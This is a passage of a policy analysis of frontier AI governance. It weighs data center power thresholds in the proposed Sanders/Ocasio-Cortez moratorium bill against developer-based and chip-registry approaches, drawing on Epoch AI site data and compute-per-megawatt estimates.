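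The result could change if the developer brought its own servers. The definition covers equipment as well as buildings, so the developer would own or operate covered equipment at all three sites, and only the location test could prevent the sites from being counted together. The bill could therefore treat two nearly identical training runs differently depending on who owned the chips (Oracle owns those at Abilene).

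Ownership is also hard to trace, because a company can put each site in a separate legal entity with its own investors. The bill does not define control, so lawyers could argue over who controls a site that two companies own equally. The bill would at least require the Energy Department to report all the "financial vehicles" involved in operating each AI data center, which would make hidden common ownership easier to find.

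### How much "at scale" repairs

The use test has no minimum number of megawatts, so it could close most of these gaps. A 15 MW site that did a third of a frontier training run would count on its own, whoever owned the other two sites, if a court accepted that someone was using it to develop AI models at scale. The 100 MW site with sparse racks would count too.

The bill never defines "at scale," and it isn't clear whether the phrase refers to the whole project or to the activity at each site. If it refers to the whole project, every site that contributes to a frontier model counts, however small its share. If it refers to each site, developers can again avoid the bill by splitting the work among sites that each do too little to qualify. The phrase might also cover uses unrelated to frontier training. A 2 MW site running a customer-service chatbot for millions of people arguably operates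 an AI model at scale, and a hospital network that reads all its X-rays with AI might too.

Checking use also raises a timing problem, because the bill restricts construction and a building's use can't be observed until it is running. An official can check rated capacity and cooling on the plans, but before a site opens, the Energy Department would have to ask the owner what it was for. An owner could truthfully say it was for ordinary cloud computing, rent it to an AI developer a year later, and violate nothing unless the change required an upgrade. On this point the bill gives up the main advantage of a power threshold, which is that the regulator doesn't have to rely on what the company intends.

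The most natural way to make "at scale" precise is to add a compute threshold, for example by covering any site that contributes to training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would close the gap for training split across sites with different landlords, but it would also bring back the problem of who counts the compute.

### What ends the moratorium, and who enforces it

From the day the bill became law, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. There is no exemption for half-finished projects and no end date. The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

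- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity."
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job displacement.
- New and upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

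These conditions carry political weight but little legal force, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium in one sentence without meeting any of them.

The safety condition would apply to AI products in general, whatever the size of the sites behind them. So the 20 MW figure would determine only which construction has to stop while Congress works on a law, not which models the government reviews. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, want compute thresholds to filter models.

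The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, including those already running. The report would cover energy, water, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and more, but the bill does not list the number of chips, who the customers are or whether anyone is training a model there. Congress would therefore learn very little about a site's contribution to frontier AI, though the energy figures would allow a rough upper estimate of its compute.

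The department would have strong powers to investigate. It could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. But the bill sets no fines or other penalties, and it isn't obvious which permits the department could withhold, because local governments issue most building permits. The department would probably have to ask a court to stop a project that broke the law.

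The bill also addresses the possibility that companies would build elsewhere. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. Comparable laws would have to meet the conditions listed above, including those on utility bills. The United States does not meet these conditions either, and in practice the ban would cover nearly every country.

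### Objections

A halt on construction is a blunt way to make AI models safer. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments that pause construction also need to gather data, require transparency and work with the companies and communities involved. They have state and local moratoriums in mind, but the point applies more strongly to a national one meant to make AI safer, because a developer could do everything the bill requires and still release a dangerous model from an existing site. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" and democratic oversight of AI the harder task. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to a ban based on "arbitrary ceilings," and the bill gives no reason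 for choosing 20 MW over 10 or 50.

Sponsors can defend the moratorium as a political tactic for getting oversight, since it ends when Congress passes a law that requires federal review of AI products. Whether the tactic would work depends on whether the people who want new data centers want them more than they dislike the review. The Brookings argument is a stronger objection to the ban than to the 20 MW threshold, which could instead trigger duties to register the site, report its chips and admit inspectors. These duties are light enough for a crude measure to justify.

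A second complaint is that the bill would cover ordinary cloud computing. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned before the bill's introduction that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The rack and cooling requirements are meant to exclude ordinary cloud sites, and they do exclude a site full of ordinary servers. But the facility only has to be able to deliver 20 kW to "a single server rack." Under a literal reading, one dense rack would make an entire 30 MW cloud data center an AI data center. Requiring that dense or liquid-cooled racks account for, say, half of the site's capacity would fix most of the problem, but it would also give companies a new threshold to stay under.

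The bill would also leave existing sites running, which is the hardest objection to answer on safety grounds. If the Abilene campus spent 100 days training a single model and did nothing else, it would perform about 7×10^27 FLOP, or 70 times California's threshold. Companies that already had such sites could keep training frontier models, and the moratorium would protect them from new competitors.

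Supporters could answer that the goal is to slow growth, and that a ban on upgrades would hold total capacity roughly where it is. This is partly right, because newer chips are only modestly more efficient at 8 bits, so even a developer who swapped chips without the government noticing would gain little at the same power. But better algorithms would help much more, and a construction ban would not slow their development. At the pace mentioned earlier, three years of algorithmic progress on frozen hardware would be equivalent to 16 times as much compute.

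Opponents in Congress have mostly talked about China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag," as Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. The export ban partly answers this objection, but it could do little about chips that China designs and makes itself. The domestic case for a national rule is stronger. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers who respond to local opposition by moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections, including one project that moved from Memphis across the state line.

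### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

When Sanders introduced the bill, Daly judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, and most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. The bill has since gained allies. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national pause in June. A month later he told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that federal guardrails should come first, with a moratorium as the threat if they failed. Kathy Castor, the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee, opposed a moratorium. Senate leader Chuck Schumer said the caucus had not taken the position "Don't build data centers." NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* found Hakeem Jeffries, then in line to become speaker, and other House Democratic leaders skeptical of a ban.

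Democrats then won both chambers after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. On November 17, members and members-elect held a press conference to urge passage of the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Hawley, a Republican, called for a moratorium of his own that month, and Sanders wrote that Democrats "must deliver." Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce until January, remained firmly opposed, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*.

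S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a similar proposal was likely but that its support was unclear. Even a bill that passed both chambers would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto, and his administration has pushed for more data centers. A national moratorium therefore looks unlikely before 2029.

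A narrower law is more likely to pass. Pallone's guardrails would cover pollution, the siting of data centers and the cost to ratepayers, and a threshold in megawatts clearly suits those purposes. New York has already used one to pause permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. If Congress follows New York, it may well adopt a power threshold without the review of AI products that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez attached to it.

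## The case for rules tied to the developer or the chips

A developer that rents 15 MW from each of three unrelated cloud companies escapes the Sanders bill's power test, because the bill adds up megawatts by location and owner. A third group of proposals would attach the duty to something that stays the same however many buildings the work occupies, either the company that develops the model or the chips, which a government could list one by one.

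### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who had predicted that split training runs would undo compute thresholds, made the case for rules tied to the developer with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes duties that begin when a company, rather than a model, meets some condition. American financial law often works this way, with a bank's size determining many of its obligations. Drug law works product by product, which suits a pill that doesn't change after it ships. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, where a sound financial product can turn risky overnight because of something the bank does.

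Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Legislators could count spending on compute alone, or also require that the company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 already combines a model test with a company test for its heavier duties, though its company test uses revenue. Spending seems the better measure, since a lab can raise billions from investors and train models for years before it sells anything.

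A spending trigger covers small models from big companies. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at math and coding and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Under the sample text, the model's training compute wouldn't matter, because the duties would apply to OpenAI itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that no single model carries. A thief could steal an algorithmic secret, or a developer could own both a very capable agent and a weaker model that contains knowledge of how to make biological weapons.

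Dividing a run among twenty buildings doesn't lower what the developer spends, and probably raises it. But $1 billion is a high threshold. At the prices used earlier, the run of a little over 2×10^26 FLOP on three rented sites would cost about $80 million. Using all 45 MW for a full year would cost roughly $300 million. A company that did nothing else could train a model at twice California's threshold and have no obligations under the sample text.

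Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply, correctly as of 2026, that this company is well behind the frontier. They accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer for regulating developers behind the frontier. A lower dollar threshold would help but would also cover more firms that pose little risk.

### Four companies, one model

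One company may own the land and building, another may own the chips, a third may run the cloud service, and a fourth may train the model. The sample text counts money spent on activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models. The landlord and the chip owner may spend far more than the trainer, but they spend it on capacity to rent out, so the duty falls on the trainer. This is an advantage over the Sanders bill, under which the outcome can depend on who owns the servers.

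The definition works less well when two independent companies each put $600 million into a shared model, since neither passes $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan list legal tools against companies that divide their spending among shells: courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owner, labor law has a test for integrated enterprises, and bank and air-pollution regulators look for common control. They expect bad-faith schemes to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. That is plausible for shells, but a partnership between real companies is different because it has ordinary commercial reasons and no common owner. The definition would cover the partnership if it included "related entities acting in concert," a phrase they use elsewhere in the paper.

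"Spent" needs a definition too. A developer that buys $1.5 billion of chips may pay the whole sum in one year but will spread the cost over several years in its accounts. A cloud company may give a lab computing time in exchange for shares, and a company that uses its own chips pays no outside provider for computing time. Each of these choices could move a developer across the threshold without changing what it trains.

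### New entrants and audits

A test based only on last year's spending would miss a new company during its first large run. The words "plans to spend" are meant to cover such a company, but they depend on its own budget, much as SB 53 depends on a developer's intentions. There is better evidence of spending plans, though, because a company raising a billion dollars has to tell investors and suppliers what the money is for, and a regulator with subpoena power could obtain the documents.

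Measuring spending by calendar year also leaves a gap. A company could spend $900 million in November and December and another $900 million in January and February, then stop. It would have spent $1.8 billion in four months without crossing the threshold in either year. A rolling twelve-month total would fix this.

Auditing is harder because the sample text counts only work aimed at models with roughly human breadth. Accountants can confirm that a company spent $1.2 billion on research, but deciding whether $300 million of that went to an ordinary recommendation system also takes engineers. The test does avoid the familiar dispute over whether to count discarded branches and repeated computation, since a spending total automatically includes both because the developer paid for them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their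 work if the rules left them out.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes a self-regulatory organization that could serve as the auditor. This is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency. All frontier developers would have to join, and its rules would have the force of law. It could employ the right mix of accountants and engineers. But it would mostly examine its members, and a company hiding below the threshold wouldn't be a member. Finding that company would take evidence from someone else, most likely whoever sold or rented it the chips.

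### A dozen owners

Two compute-governance researchers, Lennart Heim (of Heim and Koessler) and Konstantin Pilz, think this evidence can be obtained. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even if training is spread over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. If cloud firms shared their usage records with one another through a government program, they could spot a customer who split a run among several of them.

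This argument answers the case of the three landlords better than anything in the Sanders bill. It is strong for the largest runs but gets weaker toward the thresholds actually in the statutes. The article is about future runs that need gigawatts. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs only about 14,000 H100s, drawing about 20 MW, and surely far more than a dozen companies own that many chips.

Reinforcement learning may weaken it further, according to the article. This kind of training needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, so a developer could use smaller sites with lower-bandwidth links, and perhaps smaller suppliers that no one monitors.

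### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record where each AI chip is and who owns or uses it. A regulator could then add up a company's chips across all its sites without needing a definition of a "connected" site. Nobody keeps such a list now. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains about the lack of tracking for advanced chips: "we have no idea where they go."

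Location verification is a way to check the entries. In the delay-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

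Locating a chip to within 1,000 km helps detect smuggling, since it can show that the chip is not where its export license allows it to be. It doesn't identify the building, who is using the chip, or what they are using it for.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Huizenga later offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported data center AI chips. On-site inspections, attestations by a trusted American company and location pings would all qualify. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, which amounts to a registry.

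The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs new hardware. It also does not apply to chips in the United States, so the record would not cover American developers' domestic sites, including Abilene. A law that used chips as the trigger for frontier duties would have to create a new domestic registry.

The act was still pending in early December 2026. Congress may add it to the final defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backed the package on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures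 pass at up to 65 percent. The scandal concerns Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." The dispute over feasibility is now mostly settled. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are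 where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

### Sixteen H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding proposal. Governments would find and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, starting with the largest. The last two columns of this table use the earlier figures for H100s at 8 bits.

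| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Facility power of the smallest | Time for the smallest to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4 MW | 4 years |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | 140 kW | 40 years |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | 22 kW | 250 years |

The limit is this low because it is meant to prevent superintelligence altogether, and a limit of 1,000 chips would let a developer assemble a large run from many small clusters. A developer who kept every cluster just below 16 chips would need more than 900 clusters to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

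Authorities would find the clusters mainly through the records of server makers and sellers. They would also investigate sites with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which could mask a large computing load. Power use would serve as a clue rather than a legal trigger, and it would help find only the bigger clusters, because a 22 kW load would go unnoticed at a smelter.

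Beyond registration, the plan would have governments move the chips from clusters of under 1,000 into secured facilities, with international inspectors accompanying major transfers. A country could adopt only the registry, but because it would list clusters, someone would have to define a cluster, and the argument over "connected" sites would return at a smaller scale. Listing individual chips and adding them up by owner avoids this problem.

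### Privacy, paperwork and chips already sold

The amount of paperwork depends mostly on the registry's minimum threshold. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the House committee's version would require ten more federal employees and $12 million through 2031. That is a small sum, but it would fund a system built on export licenses that companies already need. A domestic registry would also cover American buyers, and a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would include a university lab with seven of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A threshold of 1,000 would exclude most such owners and still cover nearly all the capacity that matters for frontier training. The bureau that enforces export controls is also short of staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as "extremely constrained."

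Recording end users in the registry threatens privacy more than checking where the chips are does. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, say that pings protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance, and a ping does reveal little more than a rough position. But a rented chip may change hands several times a day, so a registry would have to list every tenant to identify who trained a model, and it would then become a running record of who is doing what kind of work. A tolerable compromise would be for cloud firms to keep the tenant records and for a regulator to ask only about customers above some large amount of computation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could give attackers a way into the systems that the chips run. A complete list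 of where the chips are would also be a target for theft.

Software can add location checks to many chips already in use. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, which went on sale years before Huizenga's bill. The bill requires security mechanisms only for chips exported or transferred after the rules begin, so a chip that stays in a foreign data center would not need one. But it lets the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of chips already abroad.

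An owner can hide old chips by disconnecting them from the internet. Remotely, a disconnected chip looks the same as a broken one, so someone has to visit the site to check. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could move the chips out before the inspectors came. The problem should shrink with time, because AI computing capacity has grown so fast that a registry limited to new sales would probably include most of it within a few years.

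## How well facility power reveals frontier training

Without a registry of chips, regulators and researchers have to rely mostly on AI developers' buildings to judge what the developers are doing. A power threshold reveals frontier training if most sites above it do such training and few sites below it could do it. At 20, 50 or 100 MW, neither condition holds. At several hundred megawatts, a site very probably serves a frontier developer, but its power doesn't show whether the developer is training models there or running them.

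### The largest campuses, and how outsiders measure them

The best public data come from the database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. The table below lists the five largest sites, and its last column divides Epoch's compute figure for each site by its power figure. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

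| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
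| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips, and a megawatt there yields about a third less computation than at Abilene.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then studies satellite images. Cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. To estimate power, Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the units and their fans. It uses a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, then divides the total by an overhead factor to get IT power. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling.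 The figures in the building's permit work out to about 212 MW.

Most sites offer no such check. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 20 MW, the true value could easily be anywhere from 14 to 28 MW. Its worst errors come from misreading equipment. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

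A regulator could avoid most of this by reading the utility's meter or the building plans. But neither would show who uses the site, and Epoch AI often can't tell either, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Epoch lists no user for CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, where it expected 250,000 H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. It now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok 3. A change of tenant like that does not change the building's electrical capacity.

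### What a fixed limit buys each year

The yearly increase in training per megawatt depends on how quickly chips become more energy-efficient. EPRI cites annual gains in operations per joule of 40 percent among nine widely used AI chips and 26 percent among a broader set of 47.

Epoch's site data show slower gains in computation per watt lately. By the overhead figures used earlier, an H100 needs about 1.27 kW of IT power, so a megawatt supports about 785 of them. Abilene gets 58 percent more 8-bit computation from the same power, a gain of about 16 percent a year since 2023. The next generation should do much better. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on a projected 1,632 MW of IT power by January 2028. That is almost 2,300 per megawatt, which would bring the average gain since 2023 back to about 25 percent a year.

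The record sizes of single sites suggest that computing per watt is improving faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power record has doubled every 10 months and the computing record every 7, which together imply a gain of about 43 percent a year. This figure deserves less weight because only a handful of sites set those records.

The table uses the conversion formula from the first section to show what a site could train in 100 days if it did nothing else. The 2030 rows extend EPRI's two rates.

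| Year and assumption | 20 MW site | 100 MW site | Power needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, H100s at 16 bits | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 | 41 MW |
| 2026, current chips at 8 bits | 1×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 20 MW |
| 2030, gaining 26 percent a year | 2.5×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 | 8 MW |
| 2030, gaining 40 percent a year | 3.8×10^26 | 1.9×10^27 | 5 MW |

Developers can't repeat the switch to 8-bit numbers unless they learn to train at 4 bits. But EPRI projects that training runs could last 200 days by 2030, which would double the figures in the last two rows.

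Better algorithms add far more. If they keep doubling the value of each operation every nine months, then in 100 days a 20 MW site in 2030 could train a model that would take 1.0×10^28 to 1.5×10^28 operations with today's methods. That is about as many operations as Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, could perform in 100 days now. Four more years of the same trend is a big assumption, but even half the progress (on a log scale) would make a 20 MW site in 2030 equivalent to one of 200 MW or more today.

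A fixed limit therefore gets stricter relative to any given capability but looser relative to the frontier. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is several times faster than a site with fixed power improves. The cluster that trained GPT-4, the record-holder in early 2023, drew 22 MW, and no company would try to set a record with that much power now. A 20 MW limit is therefore a poor way to identify the leading developers of 2026, but a somewhat better way to track who can reproduce the capabilities of 2023.

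### Sites above the limit that train no frontier model

The hub can't show how many sites exceed each limit, because Epoch mostly includes sites that will reach about 100 MW when complete. In its June 2026 data, 39 sites had chips running. Converting their H100-equivalents to megawatts suggests that all 39 exceeded 20 MW, 37 or 38 exceeded 50 MW, and 25 to 30 exceeded 100 MW.

The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If the remaining sites are about as efficient as those in the database, AI data centers worldwide have about 44 GW of capacity, 24 GW of it outside the database. At an average of 50 to 100 MW per site, that would be another 240 to 480 sites. This estimate is rough, but there are unlikely to be fewer than a couple of hundred AI sites above 20 MW, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

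According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, non-AI data centers used more than twice as much electricity as AI-focused ones in 2025. A power threshold alone would therefore cover many buildings that do no AI work. The Sanders bill's rack and cooling tests would exclude many of these, but they don't separate training from inference (running a trained model). Server racks typically draw 10 to 40 kW for inference and 40 to 120 kW for training, according to Abreu's *Powering AI*. The bill's 20 kW figure falls within the inference range.

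It is possible to estimate roughly what share of AI computing goes to the final training runs of frontier models:

- The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.
- Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Training and research therefore took about 60 percent of its compute spending.
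- Most of that research spending goes to experiments and abandoned models. For the three companies with usable data, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took less than a quarter of it, as Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, shows.

Multiplying the three gives an upper estimate of 7 or 8 percent. The calculation applies Anthropic's split to four other companies and uses spending as a stand-in for power, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or much lower, but it would still be a small part of the total.

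Inference seems to be taking a growing share of the rest. AlgeriaTech reports a Deloitte estimate that inference took a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and is projected to take two thirds in 2026. This is a consultant's estimate reported second-hand, but it fits what developers expect. Abreu cites a much higher figure for inference, up to 90 percent of the energy used by deployed machine-learning systems. That figure comes from 2023 research on systems in general, and is weak evidence about a developer that replaces its flagship model every few months.

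These figures are shares of computing, but a legal threshold applies to whole sites. If a campus trains a frontier model for 100 days and serves customers for the rest of the year, the threshold is right to cover it, even though most of its electricity goes to inference. Judged by site, a high power threshold is much more accurate. All five of the largest sites serve at least one leading developer, so a 500 MW threshold would cover few sites that no leading developer uses. A 100 MW threshold would cover more of them, and at 20 MW most of the sites covered would probably have nothing to do with frontier training.

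### Reading a power trace

The pattern of electricity use over time might separate training from inference even if capacity can't. Abreu describes training as long computation with fairly predictable power draw, and inference as more variable because it follows customer demand. A site whose load rises every morning and falls every night is probably running inference, while one whose load stays flat for three months might be training.

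This may not work as a legal test. Abreu's description covers typical behavior and is not based on classifying real sites from their meter readings. A large campus can do training and inference at the same time, and its meter records only the total. Operators also fill quiet hours with work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk, because idle chips are expensive. Reinforcement learning, which now makes up a much larger share of training, consists largely of having the model produce answers, so much of its load comes from inference.

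Training on a single cluster has a more distinctive power signature. Thousands of chips compute together and then wait together while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step, often within seconds. An instrument that sampled the load many times a second could detect this pattern, but a utility that records 15-minute averages, the interval in Florida's data center law, would miss it. Batteries can also smooth out the swings, and grid operators have good reasons to ask for that.

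The operator can reshape slower patterns in power use too. In May 2025, Abreu reports, the company Emerald AI used software to cut the power of 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix by 25 percent for three hours. The jobs still met their performance requirements, and nobody changed the hardware. Emerald AI did this to help the grid during peak demand, but the same software could make a training cluster's power use rise and fall over the day like a chatbot's. Training would slow somewhat, which the developer might accept to avoid a moratorium.

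A power trace could still support an inspection. If a utility noticed that a 60 MW customer classed as light industrial drew constant power around the clock, it would have grounds to ask questions, though an aluminum smelter's load looks much the same. Today the utility would mostly have to guess what the customer was doing, because data center operators generally don't tell utilities what kind of computing they do.

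### Training below the limit

GPT-4's training run was about twice the EU's compute threshold. Its cluster would have slightly exceeded the Sanders bill's power limit, but not New York's 50 MW limit. It would also have been below the 100 MW that a July 2025 executive order uses to choose data centers for faster federal permits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute and roughly 3 MW of power, according to EPRI. A 3 MW site with current chips could pass the EU's threshold in about 67 days.

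The next table takes a site just below each limit and assumes that it does nothing but train one model on current chips.

| Site | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 MW | 11 days | 105 days | 1.7×10^26 |
| 49 MW | 4 days | 41 days | 4.4×10^26 |
| 99 MW | 2 days | 20 days | 8.9×10^26 |

Falcon-180B's training run lasted 180 days. A developer willing to wait that long could train a model with more compute than Grok 3 at a single site below New York's limit.

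So even a 20 MW threshold misses runs that the compute laws cover. Lowering it to 2 MW would catch runs of 10^26 FLOP, which would take almost three years at that size, but it would also cover thousands of ordinary server rooms. Supporters of power thresholds could reply that a company with a 19 MW site is no threat to the frontier, which is probably true for now. But they could then no longer treat the power threshold as a proxy for the compute thresholds in existing statutes.

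### Forecasts of training power

If frontier runs grow to several gigawatts, a power threshold could be set far above the demand of ordinary data centers and still cover those runs. EPRI and Epoch estimated in August 2025 that the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW and that peak power was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. They projected 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projected that single runs would need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and that all American frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW by 2028. Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits, which gave it a reason to choose high numbers.

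On the EPRI trend, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would draw roughly 400 to 700 MW. All five of the largest campuses now have that much capacity, but it is much less clear whether training runs have grown that large. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that recent frontier training takes around 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 1.5 percent of Abilene for 100 days. A 500 MW run would perform 25 times as much computation in that time. Ostrovsky was writing for a general audience and may have rounded heavily, but two estimates from the same institute shouldn't differ this much if outsiders could see the runs.

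Forecasts of buildings are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power by July 2026. By Epoch's standard overhead factors, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene have now passed it, while Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are at about 0.8 GW. Colossus 2 was due to pass 1 GW in February but had reached only about two thirds of that in April. Epoch's forecast of the site's final size for the year was close, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents compared with almost 1.5 million there now.

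Anthropic's figure of 2 GW for a single site in 2027 looks reachable, but its 5 GW for 2028 does not. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in 2027, which is a little over 2 GW with overhead. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in the second quarter of 2028. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a 5 GW campus for 2028 would have to be under construction already, and it would be very hard to miss. If anyone trains a model with 5 GW in 2028, the run will almost certainly use more than one site.

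Total AI power has grown faster than the 2025 forecasts assumed. EPRI's forecast started from about 10 GW worldwide in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that powering all the AI chips sold through the end of that year would take about 30 GW. Part of the difference is that Epoch counted all chips sold, including any not yet running. The faster growth makes low thresholds worse at identifying frontier training, because it adds many sites above 20 MW that do other work.

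### Data that would settle the question

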